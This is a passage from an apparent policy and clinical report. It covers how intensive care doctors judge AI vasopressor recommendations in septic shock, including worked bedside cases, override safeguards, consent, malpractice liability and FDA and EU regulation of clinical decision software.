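Adapting the advice is a sensible response to a weak recommendation, but when the advice is unconventional and right, a doctor who moves only halfway towards the recommended dose may get only part of the benefit. The experiment could not measure that loss because it judged every choice by expert consensus. If the experts had wrongly rated a treatment as poor, the experiment would have counted it as bad advice.

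## Deciding at the bedside whether to follow, change or refuse the advice

A doctor who receives an unusual recommendation can follow it, change it, refuse it, or wait and reassess. No single response is always right, so the doctor needs a way to judge each recommendation.

### A procedure in seven steps

Published guidance covers only parts of such a procedure. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises clinicians in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* (September 2026) to check any AI result before acting on it and to document why they followed or overrode it. The guidance does not explain how to check an unusual dose. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) and the law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) add some tests from English law. The remaining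 steps are inferences from ordinary intensive care practice and the known weaknesses of these systems.

| Step | What the doctor asks | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs and patient | Are the data right, and did the developer test the system on patients like this one? | NHS Resolution, Berz |
| 2. Departure | How many similar patients have had this treatment? | Inferred |
| 3. Evidence | What supports this particular departure? | Partly Berz, partly inferred |
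| 4. Harm and time | How bad is an error, can I reverse it, and can I wait? | Mostly inferred |
| 5. Second opinion | Would a colleague do this? | Festor and colleagues, Berz |
| 6. Stopping criteria | What result would make me stop? | Inferred |
| 7. Record | Why did I follow, change or refuse the advice? | NHS Resolution, Berz, Clyde & Co |

The doctor first compares the numbers the software used with the monitor, the pump and the latest laboratory results, and checks how old each number is. This takes a minute or two. If the sensor for the arterial line sits just 10 centimetres too high, the blood pressure reads about 7 mmHg too low, which can make an acceptable pressure seem to need treatment. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) note in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that a clinician may ignore a wildly abnormal blood result as a probable sampling error, while the software may treat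 it as accurate. The doctor should also check whether the data omit anything important about the patient, such as bleeding or a damaged heart valve.

The further the advice departs from usual practice, the more evidence the doctor should ask for. Ordinary clinical reasoning is enough for a treatment that some colleagues would give anyway. A rarely used treatment needs support from the outcomes of comparable patients, and an untried one needs support from physiology or a trial.

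Berz argues that doctors may reasonably rely on an opaque system if conventional methods independently confirm its conclusion. This works well for diagnosis, because a scan can confirm a tumour, but no test can confirm in advance that a dose is right. A doctor can raise norepinephrine slightly and see within minutes whether the blood pressure responds, but that does not show whether the patient is more likely to survive.

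A simple calculation shows how harm and reversibility affect the decision. Let $p$ be the probability that the advice is better than the doctor's plan, $B$ the benefit if it is, and $H$ the harm if it is not. Following the advice is worthwhile on average if

$$pB>(1-p)H,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{H}{B+H}$$

Suppose good advice would lower the risk of death by 2 percentage points and bad advice would raise it by 6. The doctor should then be more than 75% sure that the advice is good before following it. If close monitoring would catch the error early and limit the harm to 1 point, the threshold falls to about 33%. Doctors will not have exact figures, but by the same reasoning they can try a reversible treatment on weaker evidence.

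When judging whether a treatment is reversible, doctors have to consider the damage it can do as well as how quickly the drug wears off. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, but if it cuts off the blood supply to a finger, the finger may not recover. A litre of fluid is hard to remove quickly. If the patient is stable on the current treatment, waiting an hour for another blood test may do little harm. When blood pressure is collapsing, waiting is dangerous, and the doctor should start the usual treatment while considering the unusual one.

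Habli and colleagues point out that the AI Clinician bases each decision only on the patient's current state and could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose. A doctor who agrees that the dose should rise can sometimes raise it gradually instead, checking the patient's response after each increase.

Doctors in the simulated ward seemed to use second opinions sensibly. Festor and colleagues found that they wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. It is probably best to ask a colleague for a plan before revealing the software's recommendation, so that the second opinion is independent. Asking another chatbot is a poor substitute for asking a colleague.

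If the doctor goes ahead, they should write down specific stopping criteria before the treatment starts, because it is easy to explain away a bad sign afterwards. The nurse needs an instruction such as "Stop if the fingers turn blue or if the norepinephrine dose has not fallen by 14:00", because "Review later" is too vague to act on.

The record can be short, but it should give the recommendation, the software version, what the doctor did and why. If the doctor used a chatbot, Clyde & Co recommend adding the prompt, the reason for using the tool and how the answer applied to this patient. *Augmentation or erosion* reports the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol's advice that the reasons should go beyond the fact that the system produced the recommendation. An entry such as "Declined vasopressin because the heart scan shows weak pumping" meets that standard, unlike "AI advice noted".

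### Vasopressin somewhat earlier than usual

The details in this case and the next two are invented. A patient with pneumonia and septic shock is receiving norepinephrine at 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the dose is rising. The unit usually adds vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches 0.30, but the software recommends adding it now. The inputs are correct, and the developer tested the system on many similar patients.

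The advice departs only slightly from usual practice, since many doctors would start vasopressin at this point. The evidence does not clearly favour either choice, because the VASSPR trial did not find the benefit that OVISS had suggested. Cardiogenic shock was slightly more common with early treatment in VASSPR, so the doctor should check the heart with ultrasound before starting vasopressin. The drug's effect on blood pressure fades within about 20 minutes of stopping it, so an error is usually reversible if someone notices it quickly.

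The doctor can reasonably follow this advice or decline it. If the norepinephrine dose is rising fast, starting vasopressin now makes sense. If the dose has levelled off, the doctor can wait an hour and reassess. An experienced doctor does not need a second opinion for either choice. Reasons to stop vasopressin would be pale or blue fingers, new abdominal pain or weaker pumping of the heart on a repeat scan.

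### A large vasopressor increase with leaking heart valves

Festor and colleagues give an example of unsafe advice for a patient with infected heart valves and raised blood pressure. Suppose the patient's mean pressure is 98 mmHg on a norepinephrine dose of 0.10, and the software recommends 0.70.

The doctor should first check the data. The software may have used an old reading from when the patient's blood pressure was low, or one from another patient. But the advice would still be wrong if the data were correct. A leaking valve lets some blood flow backwards with each heartbeat. Narrowing the vessels makes it harder for blood to move forwards, so more of it leaks back and fluid can build up in the lungs. The software may have no information about the valves, because the vital signs and laboratory results it receives do not describe them.

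It is hard to see what benefit could justify that risk when the pressure is well above the usual target. When $B$ is near zero in the formula, the doctor would have to be almost certain the advice was right, and the records could not provide that certainty for such an unusual patient.

The doctor should refuse without waiting for a second opinion. Adapting the advice by moving halfway, to 0.40, would also be dangerous. A senior doctor can still help decide what to do instead, which probably includes reducing the norepinephrine, repeating the heart scan and calling a cardiac surgeon. The doctor should also report the recommendation, because the same fault could affect the next patient.

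### A drug combination that is absent from the records

A third patient is getting worse despite norepinephrine, vasopressin and steroids. A language model recommends adding both methylene blue and angiotensin II. Doctors have used each drug separately to raise blood pressure in severe septic shock, but no patient in the hospital's records has received the two together.

Past outcomes cannot support this combination, so the doctor needs to find out where the idea came from. If the model cites a case report, someone should confirm that it exists and describes a similar patient. A pharmacist should check for interactions, since methylene blue can react dangerously with many antidepressants. Angiotensin II can also promote blood clots. Even if each drug is acceptable for this patient, the two may not be safe together.

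The doctor should usually decline the combination and consider giving only the drug with better evidence. If the patient deteriorated after starting both, nobody would know which to stop. The doctor should also look again for an undrained infection.

An error is likely to do less harm if the patient will probably die within hours and every established treatment has failed. Two senior doctors and the pharmacist might then reasonably agree to try the combination for a fixed period, with a clear explanation to the family and a low threshold for stopping. They would be relying on their own reasoning about the drugs, since the model's recommendation adds almost nothing to the evidence.

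### What makes an override real

According to MeriTalk, Senator Edward Markey told a US Senate hearing that nurses cannot reject the advice of some decision software without permission. Intensive care nurses often adjust vasopressors minute by minute, so they need the authority to pause a dose that looks dangerous and call a doctor afterwards.

Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the US Senate's *Right to Override Act* in October 2025 to protect health professionals who override AI output. It would require employers to allow timely overrides, train staff and set up a committee that includes non-managers and labour representatives, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*, which lists the bill as still in committee.

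Staff also need time to consider the advice. If the software starts a new dose unless someone objects within 60 seconds, a busy nurse will often fail to object. It is safer to continue the current treatment until a clinician accepts the change. The current dose may be wrong, however, so an unanswered recommendation should trigger a call.

Clinicians can refuse advice more easily when they have another plan ready. The hospital should keep its ordinary sepsis protocol up to date and have staff keep practising it, which also prepares them for a computer failure. Dose limits should be set in the infusion pump as well as in the software, so that one programming error cannot disable both. The hospital could let two clinicians, one of them senior, exceed a limit for an exceptional patient.

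Providing senior cover can take a lot of work. If ten patients each receive a new recommendation every four hours, doctors will see 60 a day. If they ask for help as often as doctors did after safe advice in the simulation, a senior colleague will get about 22 requests a day. The software would probably add fewer than that, because some of those doctors would have asked without it and asking was easier in the simulation than it would be at night. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors may need to avoid some tools unless senior advice is available. A hospital that cannot provide that advice should restrict who uses the system.

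Finally, someone has to review a sample of overrides and a sample of cases in which the doctor accepted unusual advice. The reviewers should judge each decision before learning the outcome, since a death can make a reasonable choice look careless. If managers treat a high override rate as misconduct, doctors will accept advice they disagree with, and the log will no longer record their disagreement.

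### Could overrides do more harm than good?

The main objection to unlimited override is that doctors will discard advice that is better than their own. Suppose a share $q$ of the recommendations is unsafe and each would cause harm $H$, while each of the others would bring a benefit $B$. If doctors stop 83% of the unsafe advice and 29% of the rest, as in the simulation, overrides help on average only if

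$$0.83\,qH>0.29\,(1-q)B$$

If 5% of the advice is unsafe, $H$ must be more than about 6.6 times $B$. The hospital would almost exactly break even if a safe recommendation lowered the risk of death by 3 percentage points and an unsafe one raised it by 20. If only 1% is unsafe, the harm must be about 35 times the benefit. Dose limits strengthen the objection because they remove the most harmful advice, leaving doctors fewer serious errors to catch.

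But nobody has shown $B$ to be above zero for software that recommends vasopressor doses. The doctors in the simulation rejected doses that the researchers considered safe but that were not known to save lives. If $B$ is zero, patients lose nothing when doctors refuse safe advice. The objection would become serious if a randomised trial showed a benefit.

Even then, the hospital could limit overrides without banning them. It could require a written reason and a second opinion before a doctor refuses advice that a trial supports, while letting anyone stop a dose that looks immediately dangerous. These requirements should apply only to patients like those in the trial.

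Habli and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that a clinician who works out a full plan independently gains little from the software, while one who accepts the advice without doing so has little control over the decision. This problem seems less severe when the software only prompts a closer look at cases where its plan differs from the clinician's. It may then be useful even if the clinician refuses most of its suggestions.

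Philosophers commonly hold people morally responsible for a decision only if they had enough control over it and understood it well enough. A doctor controls the final choice but does not control, and may not be able to understand, how the software reaches its recommendation. Habli and colleagues therefore want to include developers and safety engineers in judgements about moral responsibility. They are not discussing legal liability, which can fall on someone who bears little moral blame.

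### Consent when the patient is unconscious

In English law, a doctor must tell a patient about the significant risks of a treatment and the reasonable alternatives. Many patients with septic shock are sedated or too confused for this conversation. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, doctors must then act in the patient's best interests. They must consider what the patient would have wanted and, where practicable, consult the family. Relatives cannot consent on the patient's behalf unless they hold a formal power, such as a lasting power of attorney for health. Doctors must follow a valid advance refusal of the treatment.

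In the United States, state law usually lets a close relative or an appointed agent decide for a patient who cannot. Doctors can treat without consent in an emergency if waiting would endanger the patient. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* notes that failure to obtain informed consent is a possible ground for a lawsuit over AI-assisted care.

How much the doctor should say about the software depends mainly on how unusual the treatment is. Starting vasopressin slightly early is routine, and few families would expect a separate discussion of it. For the untried drug combination, the doctors should tell the family that they know of no similar patient who has received it, that software suggested it, why they agree and what they would otherwise do. They should give the patient the same explanation after recovery.

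Doctors can discuss the disagreement with the family without asking them to settle it. Berz argues that patients cannot reasonably choose between a doctor and an algorithm if they have no way to assess either. Relatives can say whether the patient would have accepted a risky last attempt, but the doctor is still responsible for deciding whether it makes medical sense.

### When unusual treatment becomes research

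An unusual treatment is not automatically research. The Belmont Report, the 1979 document that shaped American research ethics, distinguishes treatment, which aims to help a particular patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, from research, which aims to test an idea and produce general knowledge. The report adds that radically new procedures should be formally researched early on.

English courts have allowed innovative treatment for patients who cannot consent. In *Simms v Simms* (2002), a judge permitted doctors to give an untested drug to two young people with variant CJD, a fatal brain disease, because no other treatment existed and the drug might help. This reasoning could support trying the drug combination in a dying patient, but only if no established treatment remained.

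If the hospital gives the combination to the next ten suitable patients to learn whether it works, however, it is doing research and needs a protocol and ethical approval. The same applies if it withholds the software's advice from a random tenth of patients to measure the advice's effect. English law allows some emergency studies to enrol patients before anyone has consented, if an ethics committee has approved the arrangement and the researchers approach the patient or a representative as soon as they can. American rules contain a similar but narrower exception.

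A hospital can change the treatment of hundreds of patients by switching on new software and call it a service improvement, which makes it harder to see when the change is really research. The Health Research Authority (2026), which oversees research ethics review in England, has asked for more clarity about when AI-related activities count as research. Until there is a clearer rule, a hospital that expects a system to give unproven advice to many patients should probably treat its introduction as research. Otherwise those patients bear the risks of an experiment without its safeguards, and the hospital may learn nothing from their treatment.

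### Liability in England and Wales

Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent in English law if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. According to Clyde & Co, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in July 2026 that these principles also apply to AI. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the taskforce's statement is guidance and does not bind the courts.

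A doctor could easily find experts to support following the advice to start vasopressin slightly early, but not to support giving a large vasopressor dose to the patient with leaking valves. Saying that the software recommended the dose would be a weak defence. Berz argues that blindly relying on output that contradicts clinical signs may be negligent. Using a system outside its intended purpose may be negligent too.

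Refusing AI advice currently carries less legal risk than following it. Berz finds no general duty to follow AI recommendations, even when the system is more accurate on average. A doctor might have to justify a refusal if the system was lawfully in use, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand the reason for its output. A reason specific to the patient would usually be enough. However, the Taskforce thinks a professional could be negligent for not using AI, such as a radiologist who ignores an effective tool for finding tumours.

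A patient's family would also have to prove that the refusal caused the death, which is difficult in sepsis. Suppose 40 of every 100 similar patients die with usual care and 37 would die if doctors followed the software. If the advice harms nobody, it would save 3 of the 40 who die, so the chance that it would have saved any particular one of them is 7.5%. This is far below the "more likely than not" standard that English law normally requires. Courts sometimes ask instead whether the negligence materially contributed to the damage, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this approach could not apply to AI. Causation would be much easier to prove for a massive overdose.

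English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to preserve. Berz therefore expects that a hospital's failure to show what the software recommended, or how the doctor assessed it, may count against the hospital.

Most claimants are likely to sue the NHS organisation rather than the individual doctor or the developer. An NHS trust has a duty to its patients that it cannot pass to a supplier, so it probably cannot escape liability by blaming a defective tool. NHS Resolution covers negligence claims even when staff used AI outside approved processes, though it does not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

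Recovering the money from the developer may be difficult. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but it is doubtful whether standalone software counts as one. The Medical Protection Society, which indemnifies doctors, warns that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for a defective system, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. A hospital should therefore negotiate an indemnity from the supplier before signing the contract.

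Courts have not yet tested most of this. Sokol reported in September 2026 that NHS Resolution had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, but NHS Resolution says in its guidance that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care.

### Liability in the United States and Germany

American malpractice law has traditionally favoured standard care. Price, Gerke and Cohen warned in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that doctors could be liable if they followed AI advice to depart from standard care and the patient was harmed. They also expected the law to change. According to HealthExec, they thought courts would probably accept reliance on AI as a defence well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

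In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor's response to AI advice. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed the study's checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system. The system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 milligrams or an unusual dose of 4,500 milligrams, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

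*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 248 German doctors and 1,358 other German adults. The German doctors matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
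|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give standard care | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected advice to give standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted advice to give unusual care | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give unusual care | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

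The last two rows apply to unconventional advice. Rejecting it and giving standard care did not protect the doctor. In 2020 the Americans rated acceptance slightly higher, and in the later study none of the three groups clearly preferred either choice. Tacconelli and colleagues call the ratings equivalent, but their test could rule out only differences larger than half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points for the American and German adults. A smaller preference could still matter in a close case.

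These results are some evidence that juries would not automatically punish a doctor for following unusual advice, but they are a poor guide to a particular sepsis case because participants read one short story about cancer and heard no expert witnesses. Participants also knew that the system was approved and in routine use, and a jury would not hear that about an unproven dosing system. A jury would probably also hear whether the doctor had noticed the leaking valves.

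Jurors may also judge a refusal by whether the software was right. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that radiologists can appear more liable if they disagree with software that correctly detected a bleed or a cancer. But if a clinician refused a recommended vasopressor dose, a reviewer could seldom tell whether the software had been right, because the patient never received that dose.

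The experiments also covered only cases in which the patient had already been harmed. Tobia and colleagues stress that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely the treatment is to cause harm. If a doctor is confident that a dose will injure the patient, the possibility of a more lenient jury is no reason to give it.

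## What regulators require before such a system is used

No regulator appears to have authorised software that recommends vasopressor doses for septic shock. A hospital that wants to use such software must therefore find out whether the software needs authorisation and what the developer would have to show to get it.

### When advice counts as a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

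1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a monitor or other sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

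FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets these criteria. The agency issued it on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The guidance is not binding, but a developer who ignores it risks a dispute with the agency.

Whether software meets the first criterion often depends on how often someone takes the measurements. One blood pressure reading is medical information, but a series of readings can be a "pattern", which takes the software outside the exemption. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and sets no cut-off. Routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters are generally not a pattern, but hourly oxygen and heart rate readings are.

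Under the second criterion, the relevance of the information to patient care must rest on "well-understood and accepted sources". FDA means knowledge that is widely accepted in medicine or science and supported by evidence, such as guidelines, textbooks and peer-reviewed research. This could be an obstacle for unconventional advice, because a rule learned from hospital records is not accepted knowledge, even if it uses accepted measurements such as blood pressure and lactate. A developer could reply that the requirement concerns only the information that goes into the software. The guidance does not fully settle this, but in one example FDA keeps oversight of software that makes a specific diagnostic recommendation from information that nobody can trace to accepted sources.

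The third criterion allows software to give a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but not a specific treatment instruction. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Because this is only an enforcement policy, the software is still a device, and FDA could change the policy.

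To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language who the software is for, what data it uses, and how they built and tested it. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data for the patient. But software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the criterion even with a good explanation, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently.

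In January 2026, FDA removed time pressure as a factor from the third criterion for exemption, and the 29 January version of the guidance deleted references that the earlier version had left behind. Two FDA officials confirmed in a March webinar that time pressure still counts under the fourth criterion (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*), so some legal summaries are only partly right when they say that FDA dropped it. Because software has to meet all four criteria, urgent advice still falls outside the exemption.

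FDA gives many examples, and several come close to intensive care.

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Suggests several options for intravenous fluid from a hospital patient's daily blood tests | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis |
| Analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raises an alarm | Device: specific output, time-critical |
| Analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to detect deterioration | Device: pattern, specific output, time-critical |
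| Uses a radiologist's score of a head scan to identify whether to start a drug for suspected stroke | Device: specific output, time-critical |
| Estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote for patients at high risk | Device: specific output, time-critical |

The digoxin software is a device even though the antidote is standard treatment and the software needs only symptoms, a diagnosis and one blood level. Software that gives conventional advice can therefore need authorisation if the decision is urgent.

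A large training set does not exempt software from device regulation either. One example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The decision is not urgent, but FDA treats the software as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the test data or the variables behind each recommendation.

### The vasopressin rule under the four criteria

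The results below assume that a company sells the OVISS rule as bedside software. They are inferences from the guidance, because FDA does not appear to have published a decision on the rule.

| Criterion | How the rule works | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Uses blood pressure and other measurements that change from hour to hour | Fails |
| 2. Medical information | Each reading is ordinary, but FDA's examples treat pattern analysis as failing here too | Probably fails |
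| 3. Recommendations, not instructions | Advises either starting vasopressin now or not starting it | Fails |
| 4. Clinician can review the basis | Gives new advice every hour for a patient in shock | Fails |

The allowance for single recommendations would not help, because it applies only when the software meets the other criteria and only one option is appropriate. For many of these patients, starting vasopressin now and waiting an hour are both reasonable.

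The company could redesign the product to use a single set of readings and show a ranked list of options, such as starting vasopressin, raising norepinephrine or reassessing in an hour. It could also show how many similar patients had received each option. These changes might satisfy the first three criteria, but septic shock would still be urgent. The company might argue that an hour is long enough to review a recommendation. FDA gives no minimum time, but Faruq and Deoras say that software predicting a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, so a decision due within the hour is very unlikely to pass.

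### Clearance, De Novo and approval

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, with class III for the highest risk. In an order on software that recommends fluid treatment, the FDA (2024) explains that a new type of device automatically starts in class III, whatever its risk. The device needs premarket approval, the most demanding route, unless the developer can use one of two other routes.

A developer can seek 510(k) clearance by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If no such product exists, the developer can make a De Novo request for FDA to place the new type of device in class I or II. For class II, the agency writes "special controls", which are requirements for that product and every later one of the same type. Later developers can then seek clearance by comparing their products with the first one. Companies often describe a product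 as "FDA approved" whichever route it took, so a hospital should ask which one applied.

Under FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), a device stays in class III if too little information exists to write adequate controls and the device supports life, is substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or may pose an unreasonable risk. Vasopressor advice could fall in class II or class III. A company would point out that FDA put fluid advice in class II. It could also cite FDA's *Classification of the Adjunctive Hemodynamic Indicator With Decision Point* (2022), which put a tool for assessing the circulation in the same class. FDA could reply that a wrong vasopressor dose can do more damage in less time.

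### The evidence behind two authorised products

Acumen Assisted Fluid Management, from Edwards Lifesciences, is probably the authorised product closest to the systems discussed here. It suggests when a surgical patient may benefit from fluid and leaves the decision to the clinician. It is much simpler than the AI Clinician, and it is authorised for use in surgery, not sepsis.

The FDA granted the De Novo request in November 2020. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Acumen Assisted Fluid Management (AFM) Software Feature*, describes a study of 330 patients with no comparison group. A recommendation counted as successful if the clinician gave the fluid and the heart then pumped enough extra blood with each beat to meet a target the clinician had set in advance, such as a 15% rise after 500 millilitres.

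The recommendations succeeded 66% of the time (95% interval 62% to 70%), against a benchmark of 30% taken from an earlier observational study of surgical patients. But clinicians declined 324 of the 803 recommendations, for reasons such as normal blood pressure or a preference for a vasopressor, and nobody knows how those patients would have responded. If every declined recommendation had failed, the success rate would have been 37%. When clinicians gave fluid on their own initiative, it succeeded 41% of the time, but FDA warned against comparing this figure with the 66% because the study was not designed for that comparison.

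An independent committee found no harm that the device had definitely caused, but 1.4% of patients had a serious event that it may have caused. The main results did not show whether patients had fewer complications or were more likely to survive. A patient's heart may respond to fluid by pumping more blood even when the patient does not need the extra flow.

FDA lists over-reliance on the software as a risk for this type of device, and names fluid overload as one possible result. The special controls require clinical testing, usability testing, warnings and safeguards against overload. According to Innolitics, the safeguard in this product is a maximum total volume that the clinician enters. Once the patient has received more than that, the software makes no further suggestions until the clinician raises the maximum or ends the session. This is weaker than a fixed limit because the clinician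 can raise it.

The product must not be used in patients with moderately or severely leaking aortic or mitral valves, and the study excluded emergency surgery. A hospital would therefore have little evidence for using it in patients with septic shock. The FDA cleared a later version through the 510(k) route in August 2024 (FDA, 2024).

The other product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from Prenosis, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis and does not recommend treatment. The FDA granted its De Novo request in April 2024 (FDA, 2024). The product uses up to 22 inputs from the electronic record to place a patient in one of four risk categories for having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours. It is for emergency department and hospital patients whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture.

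Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reports a validation study of 746 patients in which the score reached an AUROC of 0.81 (interval 0.76 to 0.86), against a goal of more than 0.75. If one patient with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the patient with sepsis would have the higher score 81% of the time. The AUROC measures how well the score separates these two groups, but it does not show that patients receive better treatment or survive more often.

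According to MedTech Dive, it was the first AI tool for sepsis FDA had authorised, though hospitals were already using others the agency had not reviewed. FDA had clarified in 2022 that software giving a risk score for a condition should be regulated as a device. A hospital can't assume that software is lawful to sell just because other hospitals use it.

### Trials, automatic dosing and updates

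A developer usually needs clinical data before it can sell a device, so American law allows studies of unauthorised devices. If a study poses a significant risk, the sponsor needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA and approval from an ethics board. For lower-risk studies, the board's approval is normally enough. Edwards ran its fluid study under an exemption. A trial in which software advises on vasopressor doses would probably need one too. A silent run changes nobody's treatment, so it probably wouldn't need an exemption, but the ethics board should confirm this.

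Developers have more to prove if their software changes the pump setting itself, which is called closed-loop control. The Edwards product is "open loop" because a clinician acts on each suggestion. In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, FDA asks developers to consider what happens when a sensor fails or a patient responds unexpectedly, and how staff would notice and take over. Evidence that doctors can reject a suggestion on a screen would not show that they can stop a pump in time.

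Updates are another difficulty because retraining can change the advice after FDA has reviewed it. Since 2022, the law has let FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the developer describes the intended changes, how it will test each one and what risks they bring. The developer can then make those changes without a new submission. FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

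A plan that checks only average performance may miss an important change in the software's advice. Suppose the software typically recommends vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 before retraining and 0.10 afterward. The estimated value might stay the same even though the advice is now much further from usual practice. A hospital should ask whether the plan limits how far the recommendations can move, and whether the developer will tell users when they do.

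The FDA has not finished its wider guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime. It issued a draft in January 2025 and has made finishing it a priority for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Duties after sale in the United States

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days. Hospitals must also report such deaths to FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

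These reports work well for visible failures, such as a pump that delivers ten times the set dose. They are much less useful for poor advice in septic shock. If 40 of every 100 patients die with usual care and 42 die with the software, the two extra deaths will look like deaths from sepsis, and nobody will have a reason to report them.

FDA's special controls for sepsis prediction software require manufacturers to monitor the software's performance in real use, investigate any changes, assess their effect on safety and tell users how well it currently performs. The special controls for fluid recommenders contain no such requirement, although that software influences treatment more directly. FDA can also order manufacturers to study certain class II and III devices after they go on sale, including those whose failure would probably have serious consequences for health.

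### Language models

American policy on generative AI, which includes language models, is still at an early stage. FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on August 18. The agency stresses on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

According to Covington, the paper proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A model that recommends a vasopressor dose would rank high on consequences even though a doctor makes the final decision. FDA also says that a company building on someone else's model must evaluate its own finished product. A model developer could voluntarily file information about its model with FDA for device companies to cite. The paper does not explain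 how the risk levels would correspond to existing device classes.

No device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way as of September 2026, according to MedTech Dive. A doctor who asks a general chatbot whether to combine methylene blue with angiotensin II is therefore using a tool that the FDA has not reviewed for that purpose.

### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to inform the treatment of individual patients. The Regulation has no exemption like the American one for advice that a clinician can review. Rule 11 sets the device's class according to the harm that a decision based on the software could cause.

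| Possible effect of the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Serious deterioration, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

On a plain reading, vasopressor advice belongs in class III, because a wrong dose can kill. But under official EU guidance, the class also depends on how strongly the software's information determines treatment, and software that helps guide care in a critical situation can fall into class IIb. A developer could argue for the lower class because a doctor makes the decision. That argument is weak if the software specifies a dose to be given within the hour. A closed-loop system that adjusts the dose itself would fall into class III under a separate rule.

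For all three classes in the table, the developer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices against the Regulation. The developer must also carry out a clinical evaluation. For software, this means showing that the output has a valid link to the patient's condition, and that the software calculates the output correctly and achieves its purpose in the intended patients. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, a study in patients, so past records alone are unlikely to be enough for a new class III vasopressor recommender.

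Once the system is on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data and, for class IIb and III devices, update a safety report at least once a year. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or deteriorated unexpectedly and seriously.

Hospitals can build and use some devices themselves without a certificate. The devices must meet the Regulation's general safety requirements, and the hospital must keep them within the institution and explain why no equivalent product on the market would be suitable. A hospital could use this route for its own version of the AI Clinician, but it would have to do much of the work that a manufacturer normally does.

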